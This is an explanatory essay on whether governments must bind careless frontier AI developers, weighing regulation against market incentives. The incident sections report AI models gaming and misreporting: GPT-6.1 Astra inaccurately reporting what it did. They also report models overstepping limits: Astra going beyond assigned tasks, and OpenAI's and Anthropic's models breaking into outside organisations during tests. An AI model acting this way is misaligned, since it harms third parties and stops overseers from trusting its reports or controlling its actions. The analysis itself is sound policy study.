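# Whether governments must step in when some developers of advanced AI care little about safety

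## What the dispute is about and who the developers are

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) usually means general-purpose models, which learn from very large amounts of text and other data and can then write software, answer scientific questions or work through long computer tasks with little supervision. A few companies build the most capable models, and they disagree about how dangerous the technology is and how much speed or money they should give up to make it safer. The dispute is about whether the state must force some developers to make advanced AI safe if they will not do so voluntarily.

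Car makers test brakes partly because buyers want safe cars, partly because injured people sue, and partly because the law requires it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, divide a company's reasons to make its products safe into the same three kinds, market forces, liability law and regulation, and argue that these look weaker for AI than for other products. When they wrote, hardly any regulation was aimed at AI. New York and California have since passed laws on severe risks from AI, according to Vox's *The AI industry’s civil war* (2026), and part of the industry wants a national law that would override them.

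### The harms at issue

Misuse means that a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm, for instance to design a pathogen or break into a power company's network. Loss of control means that a system pursues something its operators did not intend, and they cannot correct or stop it. An accident at scale is a more ordinary failure, in which many hospitals, banks or power grids adopt the same flawed model at once. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) groups the risks slightly differently. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* summarises its categories as malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks such as upheaval in the labour market. The dispute over careless developers is mostly about malicious use and malfunctions.

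Real incidents do not always fit a single category. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several from 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI had broken into the start-up Hugging Face with stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 of its own test runs and found that its model, Claude, had hacked three organisations. Meta and Google also reported intrusions, both during tests of their models' hacking skills. No criminal had asked for any of these intrusions, and whether they count as accidents or loss of control depends on how much one reads into the models' behaviour. They came from companies at the front of the field, including two that often talk about safety, which suggests that wanting to be careful is not enough to prevent such incidents.

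### Who builds frontier models

A *frontier developer* is an organisation that trains models that are among the most capable of their time. In late 2026 the leading ones are American. Former staff of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic because they thought OpenAI was putting speed before safety. Anthropic now has the highest-scoring public model, Claude Fable 5.2. Its main rivals are OpenAI, Google, Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI, which has merged with SpaceX. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic's 5 Biggest Rivals*, Google also owns about 13.7% of Anthropic and Amazon about 14.7%, while Microsoft is OpenAI's largest partner and competes with Anthropic for corporate customers.

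China has large technology companies in the field (Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance) and a handful of start-ups, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* points out that most of them release their best models as *open-weight models*, which their American rivals mostly avoid doing. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of such a model. Once the parameters are published, the developer cannot recall them, and users can try to remove the built-in safeguards. France's Mistral and the American firms Thinking Machines and Nvidia also publish weights. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* describes how Meta did so for years with its Llama models but kept its newer Muse Spark closed.

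Estimates of how far the open models trail vary. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the scores of the best open models on 3 December and counted the days since a closed public model first reached them. The gap was 93 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open model, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American one. 80,000 Hours puts China's best models about six and a half months behind across dozens of tests, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* mentions estimates of up to nine months. Raschka compared only public models, so the open models may be further behind those the laboratories keep private.

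### The vocabulary

A street of fish restaurants will do for most of the terms.

*Safety motivation* is a developer's willingness to give up speed, money or capability to lower the risk of serious harm. A restaurant owner who throws out yesterday's fish, though no diner would have noticed, has some safety motivation. For an AI company, it can mean testing, delaying releases, abandoning projects and perhaps losing the advantage of being first. Safety motivation comes in degrees, and a low level of it need not be callousness. The "accelerationists" whom Vox describes regard talk of AI catastrophe as science fiction, and they point to the people who will die of cancer or Alzheimer's disease while caution slows the industry down. Someone who believes that will give up little to prevent catastrophe, and will feel no guilt about it. As a worst case, Askell and colleagues often treat companies as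 if profit were their only motive. They do not believe that it is, and they warn that treating companies this way can make it true.

A *binding rule* is a requirement that a public authority or court can enforce against a developer that has not agreed to it. A health inspector, for example, can close a restaurant kitchen whether or not the owner agrees. A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise that no authority can enforce as law, such as a joint pledge by restaurant owners to stop serving bluefin tuna. In November 2026, Anthropic voluntarily committed to waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. The White House accord of September 2026 sought similar promises from the whole industry.

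A *safety framework* is a document in which a developer states which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The developer writes the framework and can change it, just as a restaurant owner can change a kitchen handbook that sets the fridge temperature above which staff must throw out the stock.

An *externality* is a cost that falls on people who took no part in the decision that caused it. A diner who is served bad fish can eat elsewhere next time, but a fire in the restaurant's deep fryer can harm the family upstairs even if they never ate there. Askell and colleagues use the example of a faulty brake, which endangers pedestrians as well as the people who bought the car. They draw the standard economic conclusion that a company will spend too little on preventing harm that costs it nothing. Many of the harms people fear from AI are externalities. For example, a hospital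 that loses its records to an AI-assisted attack may never have bought anything from the model's developer.

A *race to the bottom* is a competition in which each party lowers its standards because the others might. For example, a restaurant keeps its fish an extra day so it can charge less than its rivals. The rivals do the same, and they all end up selling older fish without gaining customers. AI companies in such a race would finish in roughly the same order as without it, but with riskier systems. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, but they have not raced to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, lawsuits and market pressure already make drug companies pay for more of their failures.

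### What a developer says, does and can afford

Arguments about careless developers often fail to distinguish between what a company says it wants, what it does, and what its competitive position lets it do. Anthropic shows how much these can differ. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned of catastrophe for years, yet in February 2026 the company dropped a pledge to stop training more powerful models once their abilities exceeded its ability to understand and control them. Vox reports that the company blamed competitive pressure and the lack of regulation. But in November it delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

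Amodei's stated beliefs can hardly explain both decisions. The company's freedom to act may have changed, and so may the political climate after a summer of hacking incidents. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that six weeks is "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay of that length would use up half of a three-month lead, and a company in fourth place has no lead to begin with.

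OpenAI describes the same pressure in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. The company recalls that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories keep comparable standards. Outsiders have to take OpenAI's word for how much the pause set it back, and they have to trust developers on much else. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) found that frontier laboratories are disclosing less and that independent tests do not always confirm what developers report. Twelve companies published safety frameworks in 2025, but the *Second key update* from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources reports that implementation can be mixed and that outsiders find the commitments difficult to verify.

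These distinctions point to different remedies. A developer that wants to be careful but would lose ground by acting alone may welcome a rule that also binds its rivals, and OpenAI asks for shared standards for this reason. One that could be careful without falling behind, but sees no point in it, has good reason to resist the same rule or move out of its reach. Restraint by a single company can also change little. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the Trump administration blacklisted the company, and the Pentagon reached an agreement with OpenAI for classified work.

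### Three positions

Most answers to the opening question come down to one of these:

- The public needs rules that an authority can enforce on every developer, because the goodwill of careful companies protects nobody from a careless one.
- Private incentives are enough, because customers, staff, investors and the developers' own fear of disaster already push companies towards adequate care.
- Government action would do more harm than good, because rules on AI would delay its benefits, entrench the largest firms or hand the lead to China.

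Someone can think that markets leave real danger behind and still expect regulators to make it worse, so the case against government does not depend on the case for markets. The people involved do not fall into neat camps either. Amodei wants legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes mandatory testing and speed limits on AI that improves itself, but it also calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". OpenAI wants common limits too, but Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that its plan gives governments no specific role and does not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the terms. David Sacks, who has advised the Trump White House on AI, dismisses the push for oversight as "regulatory capture", meaning that established firms are shaping the rules to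 suit themselves. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports a milder suspicion from the investor Gavin Baker, who thinks Amodei is sincere but also that his proposals would be good for his business.

### The facts in dispute

This disagreement is partly about values, such as how to weigh a chance of catastrophe against delaying cures, but much of it is about facts.

One question is how much damage the least careful developer can do by itself. The worst restaurant on a street mostly poisons its own diners, but if a single badly guarded model is enough for a large attack, the AI industry's average level of care doesn't matter. The question is pressing because anyone can download and alter an open-weight model. Raschka calculates that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, published on 4 November, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had first reached 64 days earlier. Whatever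 safeguards Anthropic had built, anyone could now get a model comparable on that measure and alter it. Defenders can use open-weight models too. @IT reports that after the intrusion at Hugging Face, safeguards stopped closed models from helping the company respond, so it turned to an open-weight model from Zhipu.

People also disagree about how much developers gain by being first. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the race to the bottom they describe requires at least a moderate advantage to being first, and that this advantage may not exist. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some business scholars think these benefits often outweigh those of being early. If developers lose little by coming second, competition does much less harm to safety.

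Another question is whether the people who could reward safety can see it. Amodei believes they can, at least sometimes. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and he says rivals then take an interest in that practice, though this is his own account of his company's influence. Ordinary buyers are worse placed because they cannot inspect a model, just as airline passengers cannot inspect flight software.

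How well governments can make AI safer is as uncertain as how well markets can. Regulators who cannot measure a model's risk may be too strict or too lax. Askell and colleagues think existing incentives are too weak, but they accept that badly designed rules can increase danger to the public. They add that AI companies can relocate fairly easily, so a national rule might lead countries to compete to attract them.

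China is a concrete case of that worry. Amodei holds that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. She thinks the fear of losing a race no longer depends on the measurements, which have shown Chinese models behind for the past year. 80,000 Hours argues that China could not keep up as well as it does without American chips. If so, the size of the lead depends partly on American policy.

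## The case for binding rules on every developer

The case for binding rules turns on the least careful developer. Someone can accept it while believing that most AI companies are careful and that their leaders mean what they say about the dangers. In outline it runs:

1. Several developers, acting independently, can build AI systems capable of very serious harm.
2. Their aims differ, so some of them will take little care.
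3. One careless developer can harm everyone, including people who never dealt with it.
4. Persuasion and private incentives do not move every developer to take enough care.
5. Therefore only rules that an authority can enforce will protect the public from the careless ones.

The argument depends most on the claim that one careless developer can harm everyone. If that were false, a careless AI company would mostly endanger its own customers. Defenders of markets tend to attack the claim about incentives instead. The argument also assumes, without saying so, that rules would change the behavior of developers whom persuasion does not, since a law that only careful companies obeyed would do little to protect the public.

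### Ten developers, one of them careless

Suppose that developer i has a probability pᵢ of causing a disaster over some fixed period, say ten years. It gets through the period without one with probability 1 − pᵢ. If the risks are independent, so that one developer's disaster makes another's neither more nor less likely, the chance that they all get through is the product of those numbers. The chance of at least one disaster is then

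1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)

where Π means "multiply over all the developers". Take nine careful developers with a 1% risk each and a careless one with a 50% risk. (These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.) All ten avoid disaster with probability 0.99⁹ × 0.5, or about 46%, which leaves a 54% chance of at least one disaster.

| Change | Each careful developer's risk | Careless developer's risk | Chance of at least one disaster |
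|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 50% | 54% |
| Careful developers halve their risk | 0.5% | 50% | 52% |
| Careful developers become perfectly safe | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Careless developer halves its risk | 1% | 25% | 31% |
| Careless developer matches the others | 1% | 1% | 10% |

This result counts against trying to make AI safe by helping the most careful companies become more careful, unless what they learn spreads to the careless one. The careless developer matters most mainly because it has so much risk to remove. Cutting its risk by one percentage point lowers the total risk by about 0.9 points. The same cut at a careful company lowers the total by just under half a point, and a careful company has only one point of risk to remove.

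### When everyone means well

In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin released a dozen or two English rabbits in Australia, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same and had not, but the descendants of Austin's rabbits still destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use the story to illustrate what they call the *unilateralist's curse*. When any one of several actors can take a step alone, the step happens too often, because the most optimistic actor decides.

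Their model leaves out selfishness. Each of N actors wants to take the step only if it would do good overall. Nobody knows the step's true value, V*, so each actor estimates it, with an independent random error, and goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. F(x) is the probability that an error is at most x. If the step is harmful (V* < 0), an actor holds back when its error is at most −V*. All N hold back with probability F(−V*)ᴺ, so at least one goes ahead with probability 1 − F(−V*)ᴺ.

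Suppose each developer must decide whether to publish the weights of a model that is skilled at virology. The true value of publishing is −1, and each developer's estimate has an independent error that follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer publishes only if it overestimates the value by more than one standard deviation, which happens about 16% of the time. With five developers, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58%. With ten, it is about 82%. A majority vote among the five would approve publication only about 3% of the time.

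The developers in this example are not greedy or careless, and on average they judge the step correctly. So the argument for binding rules does not have to assume that developers have bad motives or different aims. It can rest on the much safer claim that their judgements differ.

A company with good intentions can also become careless. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) draws on the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes to describe how well-meaning organisations drift towards catastrophe. They face deadline pressure, earlier successes give them false assurance, and the people responsible for safety lose their independence. The paper finds all of these conditions in AI development. If it is right, a developer that is careful today may not stay careful, which is a reason for rules to cover every developer,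 not just those with a bad reputation.

Developers could in principle avoid the curse by correcting for it, as experienced bidders do at an auction. They know that the winner has probably overvalued the item, so they bid less than their own estimates. In one version of the model, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of four actors should go ahead only if its estimate exceeds 1, instead of 0. If all four do this, the chance that someone takes the step worth −1 falls from about 50% to 9%. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* emphasizes this way out, and treats it as a mistake to think that the curse afflicts everyone who can act alone. But the correction works well only if everybody makes it. If one of the four keeps trusting its own estimate, the chance rises to about 21%.

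Bostrom and colleagues consider laws as one remedy, since a law can take the decision away from whoever is most optimistic. They see a limit to national laws, because the country most optimistic about a step will allow it, and the curse then reappears among countries. The curse also works in reverse, because when any one of several actors can block a step, they will block too many good ones. Giving each of a dozen regulators a veto would therefore be a poor remedy.

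Bostrom and colleagues base their own doubts on history. Much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved of them. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* bases its objection on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the mavericks who turned out right and forget the rest, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that some extra unilateralism did them good. Neither reply settles the matter. The history seems a good reason to limit binding rules to steps that could do severe and lasting damage, and to leave most AI research alone.

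### The case as its supporters put it

Julie Guirado runs the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that criticises the technology industry. In her essay *AI Companies Aren't Evil. But They Are Reckless* (Persuasion, 2026), she blames incentives. She thinks the companies are behaving rationally in a system that rewards progress now and leaves the consequences for later. She recounts that Anthropic trained a model called Mythos that could find unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser, though the company had not set out to give it that ability. Anthropic alone decided that Mythos was too dangerous to release and chose the partners, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, that would help repair the flaws. A few weeks later it emerged that unauthorised users had gained access. Guirado wants independent tests before release, standard public reports on risk,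 protection for whistleblowers, and legal responsibility for foreseeable harm.

Anthropic appears fairly cautious in this story, since it held back a product it could have sold, and that arguably makes the example stronger. By Guirado's account, no law required the company to hold Mythos back, and she warns that the next such model might come from a more desperate company. Her picture of a government that is always the last to know is now partly out of date. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reported in July that fears about cyberattacks had pushed the Trump administration into improvised regulation twice that summer, first over Anthropic's models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

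Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, makes this case in his September article, *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (Wheeler, 2026). A month later, in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026), he objected that the White House accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. He and Blair Levin gave the economic reasoning in a 2024 Brookings article, *With AI we need both competition and safety*. They expect a race to the bottom unless enforceable standards apply to everyone. A standard that binds only volunteers gives an advantage to developers that stay out.

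Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, called the accord's promises "laughably toothless" in an interview for WBOI's *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (2026). She also complicates the argument by pointing out, in *Slippery slop*, that laws on defective products, negligence and deceptive business practices already apply to AI companies, and that prosecutors could act on the Hugging Face intrusion now. She thinks part of the answer is to enforce existing rules, though she also wants Congress to consider mandatory testing and truly independent supervision. Most of the laws she lists apply after someone has suffered harm, which is little help if the harm is very large.

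Developers have both safety and commercial reasons to want their rivals bound by rules. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, quotes an anonymous participant as saying that every employee of an AI company is in danger from the recklessness of all the other companies. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one developer's carelessness could turn the public against the whole industry, so a company that cuts corners pushes much of the cost onto its competitors.

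Axios found that Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all favour outside testing before release, but they differ on how much regulation they want. The Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) contrasts Amodei's call for "more serious and binding regulation", like that for aircraft and drugs, with Altman's preference for lighter rules. Altman told Politico that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. If two companies that both favour regulation disagree about how much harm is tolerable, letting each developer decide means that the most tolerant one sets the level of risk for everybody.

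The physicist Anthony Aguirre would go much further than any of them. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that AI which surpasses people in every area would be inherently uncontrollable, whoever built it. He proposes legal caps on the computing power that anyone may use to train or run a system, enforceable because only a few companies make the specialised chips. In the ten-developer example, he would deny that any developer poses only a 1% risk.

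### Whether developers could police each other

Companies might restrain each other without the state if a disaster at one would hurt them all. *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes how American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Through the institute, experts from each company inspect the others' plants. The author, who sits on its advisory board, credits it with making the industry safer and more profitable. But reactors needed a federal licence throughout, so the episode does not show what mutual inspection can achieve alone. The author thinks that self-regulation of AI will fail unless all the big companies take part, and that firms in other industries submit to self-regulation partly because they fear stricter government rules. He adds that the American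 government seems to have lost the ability to make that threat believable for AI.

In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists voluntarily agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. Bostrom and colleagues record that the moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in California the following February. So it is sometimes possible to persuade everyone who matters, at least for some months and among scientists who are not competing for customers. AI companies would have to keep their promises for much longer, with far more money at stake.

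A middle course is for an industry body to write and apply the rules with the state's backing. A proposal in Lawfare would model such a body for AI on FINRA, through which American brokers regulate themselves under federal supervision. The rules would still be binding if developers could not avoid them by declining to join.

### Shared flaws

The developers' risks are not independent, although multiplying the probabilities together assumes they are. Bengio and colleagues note that separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways and so may have the same weaknesses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems that act for their users, lists failures that could affect many developers at once, including poisoned training data, a flaw in a communication protocol that nearly everyone uses, and a universal jailbreak, which can get past the safeguards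 of many different models.

Whether the risks are independent hardly matters for the ten developers above, because the chance of at least one disaster must be between 50%, the careless developer's own risk, and 59%, the sum of all ten risks. It matters much more when the developers are alike. If ten developers each have a 10% risk, the chance of at least one disaster is 65% if their risks are independent, but only 10% if they would all fail in the same circumstances. So anyone who thinks disaster is likely merely because there are many developers is relying heavily on independence, unlike someone who fears one exceptionally careless developer.

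A careless rival might also raise the others' risk by pushing them to hurry. If so, making it follow the rules would do more good than the table shows. Shared flaws are a problem for the rules too, because if the law had every developer rely on the same safety test, any danger the test missed would get past all of them. A binding rule could avoid some of this by setting the level of safety developers must demonstrate and allowing several ways to do so.

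### Whether a careless developer can build anything dangerous

A developer has a 50% chance of causing a disaster only if it is capable as well as careless. In a September commentary, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto judges that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate progress at the frontier and that the others will struggle to catch up. If the careless developer therefore has only a one-in-ten chance of ever building a dangerous model, its risk drops from 50% to 5%, and the total risk falls to 13%. Halving the risk of the nine careful developers would cut the total to 9.2%, while making the careless developer as safe as the others would cut it to 9.6%, so the careless developer no longer deserves special attention.

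This objection is serious if weak developers stay weak. But a model can be well behind the leaders and still be dangerous, because the harm it can do depends on its abilities, not its rank. Raschka estimates that the best open-weight model trails the best public one by about three months. At that pace, if the leading model can do something dangerous in December, a model that anyone can alter will be able to do it by March. And if only two companies could build anything dangerous, that would be a reason to write rules for those two, both of which have already had their own systems break into other organisations. Supervising two companies would also be much easier than supervising ten.

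### Whether a careful leader can protect everyone

The leading developer might have enough time, in the months before others catch up, to prepare everyone else's defences. Anthropic tried to do this with Mythos. If its partners repair the flaws that Mythos finds before a careless developer has a similar model, that developer's model will find fewer flaws to exploit.

To replace a rule, the leader's defences would have to be extremely good. In the ten-developer example, they would have to stop 98% of the disasters that the careless developer would otherwise cause, just to match the effect of cutting its risk to 1%. Software companies can fix a security flaw within weeks of learning about it, but nobody can vaccinate a population against a new pathogen that quickly. The unauthorised access to Mythos also shows that a leader can lose control of a tool it is using for defence.

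When the leading developer pauses to be careful, it uses up the lead that lets it protect against less careful developers. Anthropic's founding strategy was to show that a careful company could succeed commercially, so that its rivals would compete on safety too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still describes this "race to the top" as the company's approach but concludes that investing in safety is not enough and that the industry must also slow down. A rule that slowed the followers as well would let the leader pause without giving up its lead.

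## The case that markets, reputation and self-interest are enough

People who trust markets can accept that one careless developer could do enormous damage, while denying that only a law would change its behaviour. They argue that even a developer with no safety motivation will take some care if carelessness would lose it customers, its best engineers or its owners' money. Askell and colleagues take this reasoning from the economics of ordinary products, and think it applies less strongly to AI companies.

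### What carelessness can cost

If a coding assistant occasionally deletes its users' files, customers who lose work switch to a rival or demand a discount, and other people hear about it. In the textbook version of this argument, buyers know how safe each product is, either in advance or from what goes wrong after release, and they pay less for the dangerous ones. Buyers also remember failures, which hurts the developer's next product. Reputation therefore matters most to a company that expects to deal with the same customers for years, and less to a start-up that will soon run out of money.

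Business customers can put their demands in a contract. A hospital can make the developer promise to cover the hospital's losses, admit an outside auditor or report failures within a day. It can also hire people who know what to ask for. Companies that stand between a developer and its customers have similar power. SpaceX, which bought xAI and its chatbot Grok in February 2026, warned in its stock-market prospectus that Apple or Google could remove its apps for breaking their content rules.

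Some safety work also makes the product better. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. Researchers developed it as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots more helpful, so a developer that cared only about sales would still use it.

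Safety work without that commercial benefit may not get done. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found that 39% were about improving human feedback and none were about the dangers of AI systems interacting with each other. The researchers expected incentives to remain weak for research on those dangers, for building small demonstrations of AI deception, and for designing systems that are safe from the start. Their count is more than two years old and misses unpublished work. Commercial incentives alone also don't account for the results, since 24% of the papers tried to explain what goes on inside a model, which is hard to sell.

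A good safety reputation should also help a company recruit. Few people can train a frontier model and most of them could work elsewhere, so a company they consider reckless must pay more or settle for less able staff. But when employees who worry about safety leave, the company loses the people who would have objected to its next decision. According to *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism*, a 2024 Interconnects essay, OpenAI promised about 20% of its computing power to a team working on how to control far more capable AI, and the team's leader, Jan Leike, resigned after disagreements with management. The essay suggests that researchers like him might do more for safety by staying at a big company than by founding another one.

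Investors who expect lawsuits or bans pay less for a company's shares, and insurers who expect claims charge higher premiums or refuse cover. Both can require safety checks before investing or offering cover. But insurers have no past AI catastrophes to base prices on, and investors mostly want growth. According to Interconnects, companies that need to raise something like $100 billion have to look normal to traditional investors, which pushes even unusually safety-minded laboratories towards behaving like any other technology firm.

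Developers may also take care because they fear lawsuits, or because a disaster could lead to much harsher regulation. Both fears are real incentives, but they depend on courts and legislatures, so they are poor evidence that markets are enough without law.

Executives who believe that AI could kill everyone have a personal reason to be careful, since their money would not save them, but this reason is weaker than it looks because each executive would bear only a tiny share of the harm. A 0.1% chance of human extinction means about eight million deaths in expectation, but it adds only 0.1% to the executive's own risk of death, which is less than a 50-year-old American man's risk of dying in an ordinary year. An executive who hopes that AI will cure the diseases of old age might even think the gamble improves his own chances of a longer life. The incentive also works only on executives who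 believe in the danger, and the developers who worry people most tend not to believe in it.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI had described Astra as state of the art in software engineering, cybersecurity and science (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). But according to Rai (2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*), it was more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately report what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its assigned tasks without checking back. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

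Believers in markets can fairly cite OpenAI's decision to shelve Astra as support for their view. OpenAI meant to build Astra into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, where it would handle long tasks with less human help. A programmer who delegates an afternoon's work wants an accurate report of what was done. An assistant that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did is a defective product, so a company that cared only about revenue might have shelved it too.

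Law and politics were also factors, however, and nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each counted. In May, OpenAI had explained in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) how its safety practices matched California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. Over the summer its models broke into Hugging Face and an Australian health database, and politicians were paying attention. The White House accord came one day after the Astra announcement. According to The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026), the signatories promised, among other things, to work with independent auditors and to try to prevent their AI from hacking into other systems. Astra's faults were in much the same areas.

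Customers can only reject what a company offers them, and the summer's intrusions mostly happened while OpenAI was testing experimental models that nobody could buy yet. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded in August by pausing its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, while it strengthened its safeguards. The usual market pressure, from buyers who try a product and go elsewhere if they dislike it, played no part in that decision. Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the company wants development to be safe inside the company as well as in what it ships, but customers can check only what it ships.

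### Mythos and the returns to a good name

Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos from the public is better evidence of restraint because, unlike Astra's defect, the model's dangerous skill at finding security flaws would have attracted some buyers. The people at risk were mostly outsiders whose computers ran the flawed software. According to Guirado in Persuasion, no regulator knew about the model beforehand, so official pressure does not explain the decision.

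Withholding Mythos from the public may have cost Anthropic little. Its chosen partners, which included Cisco and Nvidia as well as the companies already named, are excellent customers to impress. By May, federal agencies were choosing Mythos over Grok, according to The Next Web's *Grok's federal stall is undercutting SpaceX's IPO growth story* (2026). A developer can therefore refuse to sell a model to the public and still make money from it. That supports the case for markets, but it means the Mythos case does not show how much profit Anthropic would give up for safety.

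Anthropic has prospered while being known for caution. In April 2026, 34.4% of the business customers of Ramp, an expense-management company, paid for Anthropic's services and 32.3% paid for OpenAI's, the first time Anthropic had led, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). So a safety reputation is compatible with commercial success, but these figures do not show that it caused the success. Businesses may have preferred Anthropic's models for writing software, and Ramp's own economist published a list of reasons to be pessimistic about the company. The Pentagon, a very large customer, had meanwhile punished Anthropic for refusing certain uses of Claude.

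### Grok

OpenAI and Anthropic both profess to care about safety, so their decisions are a poor guide to how developers that care little would behave. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is a closer test. In late December 2025, users of Musk's social network X discovered that they could tag Grok in a post and have it undress people in other users' photographs. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI in Crisis as More People Speak Out* cites people familiar with xAI who blamed internal resistance to stricter controls, and notes that Musk reposted AI pictures of public figures in bikinis. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, examined a sample of 20,000 of Grok's images and estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 of children, according to Continental's *Escándalo mundial con Grok por la masiva generación de imágenes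 sexualizadas* (2026).

Grok gained users during the backlash over sexualized images, which suggests that customers did not punish carelessness. Its share of the American chatbot market rose from 14% in December to 17.8% in January, according to figures from the research firm Apptopia in Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026). VKTR (2026) reports that daily downloads, previously about 500,000, surged as the news broke. An analyst told Reuters that the main cause of the growth was probably X, which advertises Grok on its navigation bar and bundles it with paid subscriptions. At a staff meeting in February, an xAI executive boasted that Grok had made 6 billion images in 30 days, six times Google's figure.

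Downloads then dropped from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April. Social Media Today notes that the January peak coincided with the undressing craze and that the fall came after X restricted the tool. This is roughly the opposite of what the argument for markets predicts, since people came for the unsafe feature and many lost interest once it was harder to use. Other explanations are possible, such as boredom, and Apptopia's *SpaceX IPO deep dive on Grok and X* (2026) found that Grok lost users at a high rate even in a quarter when its daily use grew by 56%. But some customers plainly wanted fewer safeguards. Novak (2026) obtained complaints about Grok that consumers had sent to the Federal Trade Commission, and one of them supplied the title, *'I Want Everything Completely Uncensored'*.

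Economists would prefer an event study, which compares a company's share price after some news with the price that general market movements would predict. xAI's shares did not trade publicly in January, so the evidence on Grok is mostly about usage. On 6 January, in the middle of the scandal, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion from private investors, as Hinchliffe (2026) reports in *Investors are pouring money into Elon Musk’s xAI*. It had sought $15 billion, and the investors included Nvidia, Cisco and Fidelity, according to StorageNewsletter's *xAI Raises $20B Series E* (2026). They had probably agreed terms before most of the images appeared, however, so the fundraising is weak evidence of how they reacted to the scandal. SpaceX's purchase of xAI a month later, at a valuation of $250 billion, is also weak evidence, because Musk ran both companies.

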